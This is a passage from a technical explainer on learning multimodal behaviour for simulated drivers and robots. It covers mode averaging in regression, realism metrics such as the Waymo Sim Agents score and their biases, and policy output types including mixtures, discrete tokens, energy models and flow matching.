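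Even a robot sometimes needs more than one mode. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new obstacle may block the one approach a policy has kept. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that some methods draw many actions from a policy and pick the best, and that reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying variations on what it already does. Neither works well if the samples are nearly identical.

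### One recorded action per situation

Chia and colleagues also examine why modes can be hard to learn when each recorded situation comes with only one action. Different actions in two similar situations could mean that people choose freely between the actions, or that everyone follows a single rule that is very sensitive to small differences between the situations. A model can fit the data perfectly under either explanation.

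Chia and colleagues made an artificial task with four equally likely modes in every state. They trained diffusion models on 1,000 examples, split into 1,000 states with one action each, 100 states with 10 actions each, or 10 states with 100 actions each. With one action per state, the model learned to produce only the recorded mode in each training state, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly increased the number of modes it produced. With 100 actions per state, it produced all four modes about equally often.

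The difference disappeared when the total increased to 100,000 examples. The model trained on one action per state then matched the others, because the data were dense enough for it to generalise from neighbouring states.

Traffic recordings always have one action per situation, so a model of drivers will need many similar situations wherever a rare choice matters.

If the data are too sparse, a model's behaviour may still look varied across a whole dataset. Pan and colleagues ran several policies 1,000 times on Kitchen, where the demonstrators did the jobs in different orders. Regression produced about as many different orders as flow did, apparently because small differences in the situation changed which job it did next. That variety is enough for a kitchen robot. But a regression driver placed in exactly the same simulated scene 1,000 times would do the same thing every time. If it had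 learned a very sensitive rule, it might also switch from yielding to refusing to yield because the tested vehicle had moved a few centimetres.

### Simulated drivers at a merge

The tested vehicle is in much the same position as the robot. It needs only one safe way to join a motorway and can use it every time. But the simulated drivers around it stand in for the people it will meet, so the simulator has to reproduce the full distribution of those people's behaviour.

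Suppose that the tested vehicle wants to merge in front of a car on the main road. In the recordings, 90% of drivers in that position brake at −2 m/s² to let the other vehicle in, and 10% accelerate at +1 m/s² to close the gap. For simplicity, everyone within a group acts identically, and nothing in the recorded state shows which group a driver belongs to. The mean and variance of the acceleration are

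$$\mu=0.9(-2)+0.1(1)=-1.7,\qquad \sigma^2=0.9(0.3)^2+0.1(2.7)^2=0.81.$$

A regression policy learns to brake at −1.7 m/s² every time. This failure is harder to notice than steering into the obstacle, because the simulated driver brakes only slightly more gently than most people do, causes no collision and looks reasonable in any single rollout. But the tested vehicle never meets a driver who refuses to yield.

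After three seconds, a driver who brakes at −2 m/s² is 9 metres behind where a car at constant speed would be, and one who accelerates at +1 m/s² is 4.5 metres ahead. The regression driver is almost 8 metres behind, so a gap always opens, and a tested vehicle that could not safely abandon a merge would still pass every test.

Fitting a bell curve restores some variety, but most of it doesn't match how real drivers vary. The curve's standard deviation is √0.81 = 0.9 m/s², so +0.5 m/s² is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Only 0.7% of draws are higher than that, compared with 10% of real drivers. About 40% of draws fall between −1.5 and +0.5 m/s², a range in which the data has no drivers. The table shows what the tested vehicle would meet in 1,000 merges, with one draw per merge.

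| Simulated drivers | Brake harder than −1.5 m/s² | Between −1.5 and +0.5 m/s² | Accelerate above +0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded proportions | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted bell curve | 588 | 405 | 7 |
| Mode-seeking | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both modes, half each | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Even the seven refusals may disappear in a full rollout. If the simulator draws a new acceleration from the same bell curve ten times a second, the draws average out. Over three seconds, their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.16 m/s², so a mean above +0.5 m/s² is more than 13 standard deviations from the expected value. Drawing a new value from the correct mixture of −2 and +1 m/s² at every step would fail in the same way, because no driver would keep accelerating for long.

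A mode-seeking learner avoids the strange intermediate accelerations. It brakes at −2 m/s² every time, as 90% of people do, so each of its rollouts could have come from the recordings. It is an excellent policy by the standard of the robot tasks, but as a model of the drivers at this merge it has the same defect as regression, because it produces no refusals in 1,000 merges.

The learner is also likely to drop the drivers who matter most for the test. A model that always brakes has a reverse KL divergence of 0.11 nats, compared with 2.3 for one that always accelerates, so minimising this divergence favours the model that keeps the cooperative majority. In many traffic situations the difficult drivers are the minority, so a learner that keeps only the most common behaviour makes the simulated road easier than the real one.

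*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) gives an example of what such a simulator would miss. A simulated aggressive driver cut in suddenly without yielding. The driving system under test failed to anticipate this, continued straight and collided.

One such collision is enough to reveal a weakness, and a simulator in which half the drivers refuse would reveal it sooner than one with the recorded proportions. But refusals would then be five times too common, which would distort any estimate of the crash rate. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) describes an earlier traffic model, NeuralNDE, that deals with this by calibrating the frequency of safety-critical events to real statistics.

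Low collision rates among simulated drivers can be as misleading as high success rates among robots. In the experiments of *nuPlan-R* (2025), a test of driving systems in simulated traffic, one traffic model had the fewest collisions and departures from the road, but reducing them made its behaviour less realistic and less reactive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers to measure realism by how closely simulated behaviour matches the distribution of human driving, because the alternative it considered consists mainly of safety checks against fixed thresholds, which the mode-seeking driver at the merge would pass easily.

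Simulated drivers must match the recorded proportions and also react plausibly to whatever the tested vehicle does. Rahmani and colleagues treat these as separate aims and note that they may need different models. The 10% at this merge comes from how people responded to the vehicles in the recordings. If the tested vehicle signals earlier or leaves a larger gap, fewer drivers might refuse, and a simulator that kept the figure at 10% would then be wrong.

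## How can one tell whether simulated drivers match real ones as a population?

A developer can simulate the same merge a thousand times, but a recording shows only one outcome. Some realism measures compare each rollout with the recording of its own scene. Others pool many scenes and compare the totals, which shows how often each behaviour occurs but can hide the situations in which those frequencies are wrong.

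### Distance from the recorded path

The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between an agent's simulated and recorded positions, averaged over time steps, agents and scenes. A variant simulates each scene several times and counts only the rollout closest to the recording. Igl and colleagues, who used both to evaluate Symphony, define this minimum as

$$\text{minSADE}=\frac{1}{KNT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\min_{\tau'\in R_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta\big(s^{i}_{k,t},\,s'^{\,i}_{k,t}\big),$$

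where K is the number of recorded scenes, R_k the set of rollouts of scene k (16 in their experiments), N the number of agents, T the number of steps and δ the straight-line distance. The minimum picks one rollout for the whole scene. Other papers choose the best rollout separately for each agent, so two cars can both get a low error even if no single rollout has both of them right.

Suppose that at the hypothetical junction, where 70% of drivers go straight on and 30% turn right, the two groups end up 20 metres apart. The distances in the table are between final positions only, and the last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and recorded choices.

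| Model | Mean distance | Closest of 16 rollouts | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway between the exits | 10 m | 10 m | 0.69 |
| Always straight on | 6 m | 6 m | 0.12 |
| Half straight on, half right | 10 m | under 0.001 m | 0.02 |
| 70% straight on, 30% right | 8.4 m | 0.02 m | 0 |

The model with the correct proportions has a larger mean distance than the one that never turns, because its rollouts often take a different exit from the one the recorded car took. With more than two exits, ADE can also favour a model that averages them. Suppose three equally common exits are each 20 metres from the other two. A car that stops in the middle is on average 11.5 metres from the recorded car's exit, while a model that sends every car to one of the exits averages 13.3 metres, whatever proportions it uses. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) add in *RLFTSim* that once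 an agent has left the recorded path, an abrupt return to it may not be the most realistic next action.

The minimum over rollouts rewards coverage, but it barely measures whether behaviours occur at the right frequency. If one driver in a hundred does something unusual, a model with the right frequency shows it in at least one of 16 rollouts only 15% of the time. A model that makes it twenty times too common shows it at least once 97% of the time, and still nearly always includes the ordinary behaviour.

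The two measures can also rank real models in opposite orders. Montali and colleagues reported an ADE of 2.50 metres for a model that repeated its single most likely future 32 times, and 3.86 metres for the winner of the 2023 Waymo competition. When only the closest rollout was counted, the repetitive model's error was still 2.50 metres, but the winner's fell to 1.67.

### Comparing distributions of features

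To compare frequencies directly, one can reduce each trajectory to a number, such as how sharply it turns, and compare the histograms for simulated and recorded trajectories. Igl and colleagues do this where lanes branch. They compute the average curvature of each branch the simulated agents take, sort the results into 201 bins, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the histogram of recorded trajectories. The same calculation works for progress, the distance each agent covers, which reflects how fast agents drive and how often they stop.

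This ranks the models correctly at the junction, but a pooled total can be right even when its parts are wrong, as with the lane reserved for right turns. A model can also match well without any variety within a scene, because a deterministic model can go straight on from some starting positions and turn right from others.

Each histogram also covers only one chosen feature. Curvature contains almost no information about who yields to whom, and Igl and colleagues leave a measure of passing and yielding to future work. Their divergence did detect a loss of variety in Symphony that the minimum distance missed. Montali and colleagues found in their own experiments that another kind of pooled comparison, based on distances between distributions of speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), was less sensitive.

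### Collisions and departures from the road

Igl and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of scenes in which at least one model-controlled agent collides, and they also measure the percentage of time these agents spend off the road. These rates help find broken models, but Montali and colleagues point out that agents that never move can have a collision rate of zero.

A simulator's collision rate has to be compared with the rate in the recordings, counted in the same way, not with zero. When Igl and colleagues replayed the recordings, they counted collisions in 0.99% of scenes in Waymo's internal data and 3.04% in its public data. They attribute these partly to perception errors and to the use of rectangular boxes for objects that are not rectangular. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic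 Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) find collisions for 0.56% of moving agents in replayed recordings, but in 5.2% of scenes.

### How the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge calculates its score

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge combines several of these ideas. Montali and colleagues describe the calculation, and Waymo's official *Sim Agents* page lists the features in the 2025 version.

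1. Entrants simulate every test scene 32 times, for eight seconds each. The 2023 version evaluated 44,520 scenes.
2. The evaluator computes ten features for each scored agent. Four describe its motion: speed, acceleration, and the angular versions of both. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether the agent collides. The other three are distance to the road edge, leaving the road, and running a red light.
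3. It sorts the simulated values into a separate histogram for each agent and feature. Values from all time steps go into the same histogram, so an agent's speed has 32 × 80 = 2,560 entries. A collision or road departure counts at most once per rollout, which gives 32 entries. A small constant, 0.1, goes into every bin so that none has a probability of zero.
4. It finds the bin that contains the recorded value. If 15% of the simulated speeds are in that bin, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.15.
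5. It combines the likelihoods into one number for the whole submission, where higher is better.

Ahmadi and colleagues write out how the likelihoods combine within a scene. Together with the average over scenes given by Montali and colleagues, the total is

$$M=\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j}w_j\,m_{ij},\qquad m_{ij}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{(a,t)\in V_i}\log \hat P_{ija}(x_{ijat})\Big).$$

Here S is the number of scenes, wⱼ is the weight of feature j, Vᵢ is the set of agents and time steps scored in scene i, and P̂ is the probability that an agent's histogram assigns to the recorded value x. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examines a nine-feature version that gives collisions and road departures 25% of the weight each and the four motion features 20% in total.

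Montali and colleagues pooled the time steps on purpose, so that a model would not have to brake at the same moment as the recorded driver. As a result, the score doesn't depend on the order of the time steps. It also can't distinguish lasting habits from constant switching. For example, a car that drives slowly in 70% of its rollouts and a car that drives slowly for 70% of every rollout can produce the same speed histogram.

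The recordings also show only one course of action by the tested vehicle, and entrants simulate that vehicle too. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how the agents would react to a different driving system. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with vehicles that the entrants do not control.

### Can one recorded future per scene reward variety?

*Flow-ERD* and Cornelisse both criticise the challenge for comparing a model with a single recorded future, when people could reasonably have acted differently. *Flow-ERD* concludes that the score cannot distinguish a model that fits the recorded future from one that captures the plausible alternatives.

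A single outcome per scene is not in itself the problem. Weather forecasters also see only one outcome per day, yet over many days it is possible to tell whether rain follows on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. What matters is how the score averages the outcomes. Suppose that 70% of recorded drivers go straight on, and that a model gives this choice a probability p. Averaging the logarithm of the probability given to each driver's actual choice gives

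$$0.7\ln p+0.3\ln(1-p),$$

while averaging the probabilities themselves gives 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p).

| Forecast (straight on/right) | Average log-probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 50/50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 95/5 | −0.93 | 0.68 |
| 100/0 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The average log-probability is highest when the forecast matches the true proportions. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The average probability rises linearly with p, so under that score, forecasting that everyone goes straight on scores best.

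The challenge score lies between these two cases. It averages logarithms over the agents and time steps within a scene, but exponentiates the result before averaging over scenes. If only one agent is scored and its choice puts a feature in one of two bins throughout the rollout, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the score averages plain probabilities over scenes. The model then gets the highest score by never producing the less common choice.

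More scored agents bring the optimum closer to the truth. With n agents, each one's probability enters the scene's score as its n-th root. If they choose independently, the best forecast maximises

$$0.7\,p^{1/n}+0.3\,(1-p)^{1/n},$$

which makes the ideal shares proportional to 0.7 and 0.3 raised to the power n/(n − 1). The following table ignores the small constant added to each bin.

| Agents scored in each scene | Best share for a behaviour shown by 30% of drivers | Best share for one shown by 1% |
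|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.6% |

The complaint is partly right, but for a different reason. A model can earn credit for variety even when each scene has only one recorded future, but the challenge's order of averaging favours models that produce the minority behaviour less often than real drivers do. This bias is small for a common alternative in a busy scene and large for a rare one in a quiet scene. It is also stronger when the agents' choices depend on one another, because several drivers reacting to the same event are closer to a single sample than to several independent ones.

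Thirty-two rollouts are also too few to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. If a model shows a behaviour 1% of the time, as real drivers do, the behaviour is missing from 72% of its sets of 32 rollouts. For a yes-or-no feature with the challenge's constant of 0.1 in each bin, even a pure log score would therefore rank this model slightly below one that never shows the behaviour, with an average score of −0.064 compared with −0.061.

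The logarithm within a scene does reward variation among a model's simulated futures. A driver's recorded speed moves through several bins, and a model that misses some of them gets a very low likelihood there. In experiments by Montali and colleagues, a model scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it sampled futures according to their estimated probabilities. This shows that the score can reward spread, but not that the spread had the right proportions.

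Any bias in the score matters more once developers train on it. Ahmadi and colleagues use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so if it favours common behaviour, the model could learn to do the same.

### Reading the leading scores

Montali and colleagues also scored the real recordings, by copying each recorded future 32 times. The copies scored 0.722, compared with 0.645 for the 2023 winner and 0.155 for agents that moved at random. The copies score below 1 because the metric pools values over time. A car that speeds up spreads its values over several bins, so none of those bins has a probability of 1.

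Montali and colleagues regard 0.722 as a practical upper limit, but a perfect model of traffic would probably score less. The copies contain what drivers actually did in each scene, while a perfect model would give only probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a driver goes straight on. Nobody can calculate its score without knowing the true probabilities, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement remains.

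In the 2025 version, *Flow-ERD* reports the highest score, 0.7878. The metrics have changed, so this does not mean that its agents are more realistic than the recordings. The 2024 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists new histogram bins, smoother speed estimates and better collision checks, and the 2025 version added a red-light metric. The closest to a newer score for the recordings is 0.820, which Cornelisse obtained with a re-implementation of the nine-feature version on scenes without recorded collisions or road departures. Random driving scored 0.454 on the same scenes, so the useful part of the scale is much narrower than 0 to 1.

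The leading models have very similar scores. SMART, a widely used model that builds each path from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, scores 0.7814 in the same comparison, 0.0064 below the top score. SUMO, an established simulator whose drivers follow hand-written rules, scores 0.653 on the 2024 metrics in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

Collisions can have an outsized effect on these numbers. Cornelisse took copies of the recordings and added one artificial collision to every rollout, which lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding many collisions to a single rollout barely changed it, because the score depends on whether a rollout has any collisions, not how many.

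In a random sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and road departures in 16.3%, and thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. Copies of the recordings with all these events removed scored 0.72, well below copies that kept them. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites this analysis as a reason to treat the challenge as a secondary test and rely mainly on the share of physically valid scenes.

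This objection is only partly right for a simulated population. Rewarding a model for reproducing labelling errors is clearly a fault. But real drivers do crash, and Montali and colleagues warn that minimising collisions can remove the tail of the distribution, which includes distracted drivers. A model can also score highly and still crash too often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a version of SMART scored 0.755, while agents trained mostly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725, even though SMART collided more often.

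### Why spread does not establish frequency

*Flow-ERD* proposes to measure variety separately with Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD), which does not use the recorded future at all. It takes K rollouts of the same scene and averages the distance d between every pair:

$$\text{CPD}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<k'}d\big(\tau_i^{(k)},\tau_i^{(k')}\big).$$

The distance is a root mean square of the gaps between agents' positions, scaled so that vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are comparable. Identical rollouts have a CPD of zero.

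If we leave out the scaling and again count only final positions, the expected distance between two rollouts for one car at the junction is 2p(1 − p) × 20 metres. The correct model gets 8.4 metres. A model that splits drivers equally gets 10, so a developer who maximised CPD would choose the wrong proportions. A model that reversed the correct proportions, with 70% turning right, would also get 8.4. Developers cannot compute a target value from the recordings, since they contain only one future per scene.

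Spread can also come from bad driving. Cars that drift off course in different directions have a high CPD without making distinct choices. *Flow-ERD* acknowledges this problem, and much of the variety in its most widely spread variant came from cars slipping sideways. It therefore adds a stricter version of CPD that sets a vehicle's contribution to zero if it collides or crosses the edge of the road during the rollout. This removes some of the false variety but does not address the problem of frequency.

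Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy divides its attempts among known behaviours, has the same weakness. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) uses it to evaluate robots on a scale from 0, for always doing the same thing, to 1, for using every behaviour equally. In that benchmark, 1 is also the correct value, because the data contain about the same number of demonstrations of each behaviour. In one task, the robot can pass a set of obstacles in 24 ways, and there are four demonstrations of each. At the junction, the correct value would be 0.88, but a model with the proportions reversed would also score 0.88.

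They also had to repeat each task from the same starting position, because a deterministic policy can otherwise get a high entropy by behaving differently from different starts. Pooled histograms of curvature have the same weakness.

### Judging all the moving agents

The challenge scores only some agents, chosen partly because their recordings are long enough. Wang and colleagues propose measures of what they call behavioural rationality that cover every moving agent in the scene. These measures compare the simulated and recorded distributions of speed, turning speed and distance to the nearest agent. They also count collisions and road departures, per agent and per scene, and scenes in which a vehicle runs a red light or stays stopped at a green one.

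An example from Wang and colleagues shows that a simulated car can match a recording and still behave abnormally. The recorded car slows down, probably for an obstruction that the recording vehicle's sensors could not detect, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. One model imitates the braking and stops in the middle of an empty road, receiving a challenge score of 0.612. With CRAFT, their method for steering a trained model away from actions likely to lead to abnormal behaviour, the car keeps going and scores 0.510.

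Wang and colleagues treat lower rates of collisions, road departures and traffic-light violations as better. This works for now because every model they tested has more of these events than the recordings do. CRAFT reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, still about twice the 5.2% in the recordings. Reducing it below 5.2% would make the traffic less realistic, unless the recorded collisions are mostly errors.

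CRAFT also brought the distributions of speed and turning speed closer to the recordings, but its challenge score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to correcting behaviour that was close to the recordings but made no sense in the simulated scene. Another possible reason is that CRAFT's rollouts of the same scene varied too little. The average displacement error over 32 rollouts improved from 3.88 to 3.55 metres, but the error of the closest rollout rose from 1.99 to 3.34 metres. Since the closest rollout was hardly better than the average, the rollouts were probably very similar. The pooled distributions could still improve, because they do not measure whether a car would behave differently if the same scene were run again.

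## Can a policy represent many different actions directly?

Simulated drivers may lack variety because the policy's output cannot represent it. A single bell curve, for example, cannot represent both the left swerves (−1) and the right swerves (+1) around the obstacle in the road. Engineers mainly use four kinds of output that can: mixtures of bell curves, lists of discrete actions, energy functions, and generators that turn noise into actions. Each can represent both swerves exactly or almost exactly, but can still lose one of them during training or sampling.

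### Mixtures of bell curves

Christopher Bishop described the mixture density network in 1994. For each state, the network outputs K bell curves and a weight wₖ for each, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\,\mathcal N\big(a;\mu_k(s),\sigma_k^2(s)\big).$$

The loss is the usual cloning loss, −log π(a|s). To sample an action, the simulator picks a curve with probability equal to its weight, then draws from that curve. Two curves are enough to match the drivers at the obstacle, whether they split 50/50 or 70/30.

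Training may not find that match, however. Many models of traffic use a "winner-takes-all" loss, which Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniMM*, derive as an approximation to the full likelihood. For each recording it adjusts only the curve k* that fits best, and raises that curve's weight:

$$\mathcal L=-\log \mathcal N\big(a;\mu_{k^*},\sigma_{k^*}^2\big)-\log w_{k^*}.$$

Suppose the two curves start centred on −3 and 0. Every recorded swerve is closer to 0, so training updates only the curve at 0 and keeps it at the average of all the swerves, which is 0. The other curve never moves. The policy then steers into the obstacle even though it has two curves.

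The full likelihood instead divides each recording among the curves according to how well each one explains it. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and equal weights, the idle curve receives 18% of the credit for each left swerve, which pulls it towards −1. If the standard deviations are 0.1, its share is practically zero and it stays idle.

A common remedy is to give each curve a fixed reference trajectory, called an anchor, and assign every recording to the curve with the nearest anchor. A bad initialization can no longer leave a curve unused. But if two modes are closest to the same anchor, a single curve averages them.

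### Discrete actions with offsets

A policy can also choose from a list of typical actions. *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) builds this list by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the recorded actions to get k cluster centres. Each recorded action equals its nearest centre plus a small offset. The network takes the last few observations and outputs a probability and an offset for each centre. To act, the policy samples a centre according to these probabilities and adds that centre's offset.

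The offsets are trained with squared error, but the loss includes only the offset for the centre that the recorded action belongs to. Training therefore does not average left and right swerves together if they belong to different centres.

To train the probabilities, Shafiullah and colleagues use the focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct centre. This loss concentrates training on examples where p is low, but it also moves the best probabilities away from the true proportions. If 70% of drivers go straight on and 30% turn right, the focal loss with γ = 2, a common setting, is lowest when the policy turns right 42% of the time. A behaviour shown by 1% of drivers would appear in about 15% of draws. That helps a robot that needs to learn every way of doing a task, but it would badly distort a simulated merge. Ordinary cross-entropy, which is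 the focal loss with γ = 0, is lowest at the true proportions.

In a task where a robot had to push two blocks into two squares, the Behavior Transformer succeeded in 71% of rollouts, while none of six other methods ever did. This is weaker evidence for discrete actions than it looks, because the regression policy in the comparison was a simple network without the transformer's memory. Datres and colleagues later found that regression with a stronger network did almost perfectly on a similar task. In a driving task with two routes around a building, simple regression reached the goal in 98% of rollouts, as often as the Behavior Transformer.

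### Energy functions

An energy-based policy takes a state and a candidate action together and outputs a single number, the energy E(s, a). Low energy means high probability:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

The energy can have a valley at every mode, with no limit on their number. The difficulty is Z(s), the sum or integral of the numerator over all actions, which is usually too expensive to compute. Antonelo, Couto and Möller (2025), in *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*, train a driving policy with a common substitute. For each recorded action they draw 1,024 counterexamples ãⱼ, and the network learns to tell the recorded action from them:

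$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{e^{-E(s,a)}+\sum_j e^{-E(s,\tilde a_j)}}.$$

To sample an action, the program starts with 16,384 candidates, turns their energies into probabilities, draws a new set according to those probabilities, and adds some noise. It does this for five rounds, adding less noise each time. The standard version then returns the candidate with the lowest energy, so it nearly always ends in the same low-energy region. Antonelo and colleagues instead draw the final action at random from the last set, so it can come from other low-energy regions too.

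The policy picks the less common action less often than it should, because each round favours the deeper valley again. Suppose the energies correctly encode odds of 70 to 30, the candidates start evenly divided between the two valleys, and the noise seldom moves a candidate from one valley to the other. Four rounds of redrawing and the final draw each multiply the odds by 70/30, so the policy picks the more common action 98.6% of the time instead of 70%.

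The choice of counterexamples also affects how often the policy produces each action. If they cover all actions evenly, the energies can match the true proportions. Antonelo and colleagues instead add noise to recorded actions, which gives the network more realistic alternatives to reject. But the energy that minimises this loss depends on how much more common an action is in a given state than among the counterexamples. If right turns make up 30% of the choices at a junction but only 5% of the counterexamples, sampling directly from those energies would produce a right turn 89% of the time, unless the simulator corrected for the difference.

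Antonelo and colleagues trained an energy-based policy on 36 minutes of driving by a rule-based program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program followed routes that the policy could not see, so the same view of a junction could lead to different turns. The learned energies had several minima in such places. But plain cloning reached higher scores sooner for distance driven without running red lights, a measure that does not reward variety.

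### Diffusion and flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to move random noise towards recorded actions. For each example, the training program draws noise a₀ from a standard bell curve, takes a recorded action a₁, and mixes them as a_λ = (1 − λ)a₀ + λa₁, with λ between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb E_{\lambda,a_0,(s,a_1)}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(a_\lambda,\lambda,s)-(a_1-a_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

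To sample, the policy starts from fresh noise at λ = 0 and follows the predicted velocities in small steps to λ = 1. Diffusion policies similarly learn to remove noise a little at a time.

This is a squared error, so it ought to average, and it does. In *MARS Policy*, Jia and colleagues explain that the loss averages the velocities, while the random starting point keeps the final actions apart. The obstacle shows how. If we ignore the small variation within each swerve, the best possible velocity at a point a is

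$$v^*(a,\lambda)=\frac{m(a,\lambda)-a}{1-\lambda},\qquad m(a,\lambda)=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\lambda a}{(1-\lambda)^2}\Big),$$

where m is the average of the swerves that could have produced that point. At λ = 0 the point is pure noise and could belong to either swerve, so m = 0 and the velocity leads towards the obstacle. By λ = 0.8, a point at 0.2 almost certainly came from a right swerve, and m is 0.999. The average then includes hardly any left swerves. Positive noise ends at +1 and negative noise at −1. If 70% of drivers went right, the boundary would move to −0.52, and 70% of noise values lie above that.

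Taking too few steps brings the averaging back. A single step from λ = 0 lands exactly on 0, whatever the noise. With two equal steps, 42% of draws still hit the obstacle, and with ten, about one in 10,000 does. These figures assume the network has learned the best velocity perfectly, which is hard because that velocity changes very sharply near the boundary.

A network's output may also depend too little on the noise. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, some policies nearly always turned the block in the same direction, even though they could represent both turns.

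### The limit on smooth generators

Datres and colleagues prove how sharp the change has to be. The complete sampler for one state maps noise to a finished action. It has Lipschitz constant L if two noise values a distance d apart always produce actions at most L × d apart, so a smaller L means a smoother sampler. If the modes are at least Δ apart, the regions of noise that produce them must be at least Δ/L apart, and the noise between those regions must produce actions that belong to no mode.

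The noise follows a bell curve, so there is only a limited amount of probability to divide between the modes and the gaps. Let N be the number of modes that each receive a probability above η. Then

$$N\le 1+\left\lfloor\frac{2\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\eta)|+1\big)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\eta}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta}\right\rfloor,$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard bell curve. In words, a smooth sampler cannot give much probability to many widely separated modes. With η = 1%, the bound is about 1 + 545 L/Δ, which is generous: 16 modes need a ratio L/Δ of only 0.03.

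A second bound is more informative because it includes the bridge mass B, the probability of an action outside every mode. With φ for the density of the bell curve,

$$L\,B\ge (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\eta)\big).$$

For the four navigation tasks with known modes, the table compares the steepness L/Δ that this formula requires with the steepness Datres and colleagues measured for their flow policy. The required value is for a policy that gives every mode more than 1% probability and produces at most 1% invalid paths.

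| Task | Modes | Required L/Δ | Measured L/Δ | Invalid paths | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 4.0 | 17.7 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.6 | 53% | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.7 | 59% | 0.41 |

The policy was steep enough on the two tasks where it succeeded and far too smooth on the other two. A diffusion policy showed nearly the same pattern.

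However, the bound explains only part of the failures. At the measured steepness, at least about 8% of paths must be invalid on Radial and 11% on Corridor, but the policy produced far more. The true minimum may be lower, because Datres and colleagues measured steepness only along sampled lines through the noise and could have missed steeper places. Most of the invalid paths must therefore have another cause, perhaps that training used the noise inefficiently.

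Mixtures and discrete policies avoid this constraint when they choose a component or a centre, because that choice is discontinuous. The constraint is probably milder in traffic than in these tasks, where the policy had to choose a complete 60-step path in one draw. A simulated driver who replans every half-second has few clearly separate options at any one time.

### Motion as a sequence of tokens

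Most leading traffic models have used discrete choices. A next-token model represents driving as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text, but each token is a short movement from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer takes the map and all agents' movements so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. The simulator samples one token per agent, moves the agents, and repeats. Training uses cross-entropy, so this is behavioural cloning with a long list of actions and no offsets. At least seven of the top 15 entries in the 2025 Waymo competition built on one such model, SMART.

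In *Trajeglish*, Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023) build the vocabulary with a method they call k-disks. They collect many recorded movements, each lasting a tenth of a second, and pick one at random. They then discard all movements within about 3.5 centimetres of it and pick again, until they have picked 384. To translate a recording into tokens, they choose each token starting from the position the previous token reached, so that small errors do not add up. The average error is about a centimetre, compared with 14 centimetres for an evenly spaced grid of position and heading with about the same number of tokens. Translating the recordings created no extra collisions.

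But k-disks can only pick movements that someone recorded. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TrajTok*, point out that no setting of the method can extend its coverage beyond the data. They combine recordings with a grid instead:

1. They take all recorded half-second movements and add a mirror image of each, so that left and right have equal coverage.
2. They divide the possible endpoints into small cells, 10 by 5 centimetres for vehicles.
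3. They drop occupied cells with few occupied neighbours, which are probably noise, and add empty cells with many.
4. Each remaining cell supplies one token: the average of its recorded movements or, if it has none, a smooth curve to its centre.

This gives 8,040 tokens for vehicles, 3,001 for cyclists and 2,798 for pedestrians. In tests on part of the training data, this vocabulary scored 0.7579 for realism, against 0.7446 for the best k-disks vocabulary, which had 2,048 tokens per agent type. A TrajTok vocabulary with about 2,000 vehicle tokens and fewer for the others still scored 0.7533, so the choice of movements mattered more than their number. Still larger vocabularies did slightly worse with both methods, probably because each token then has fewer examples.

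### What a finite vocabulary leaves out

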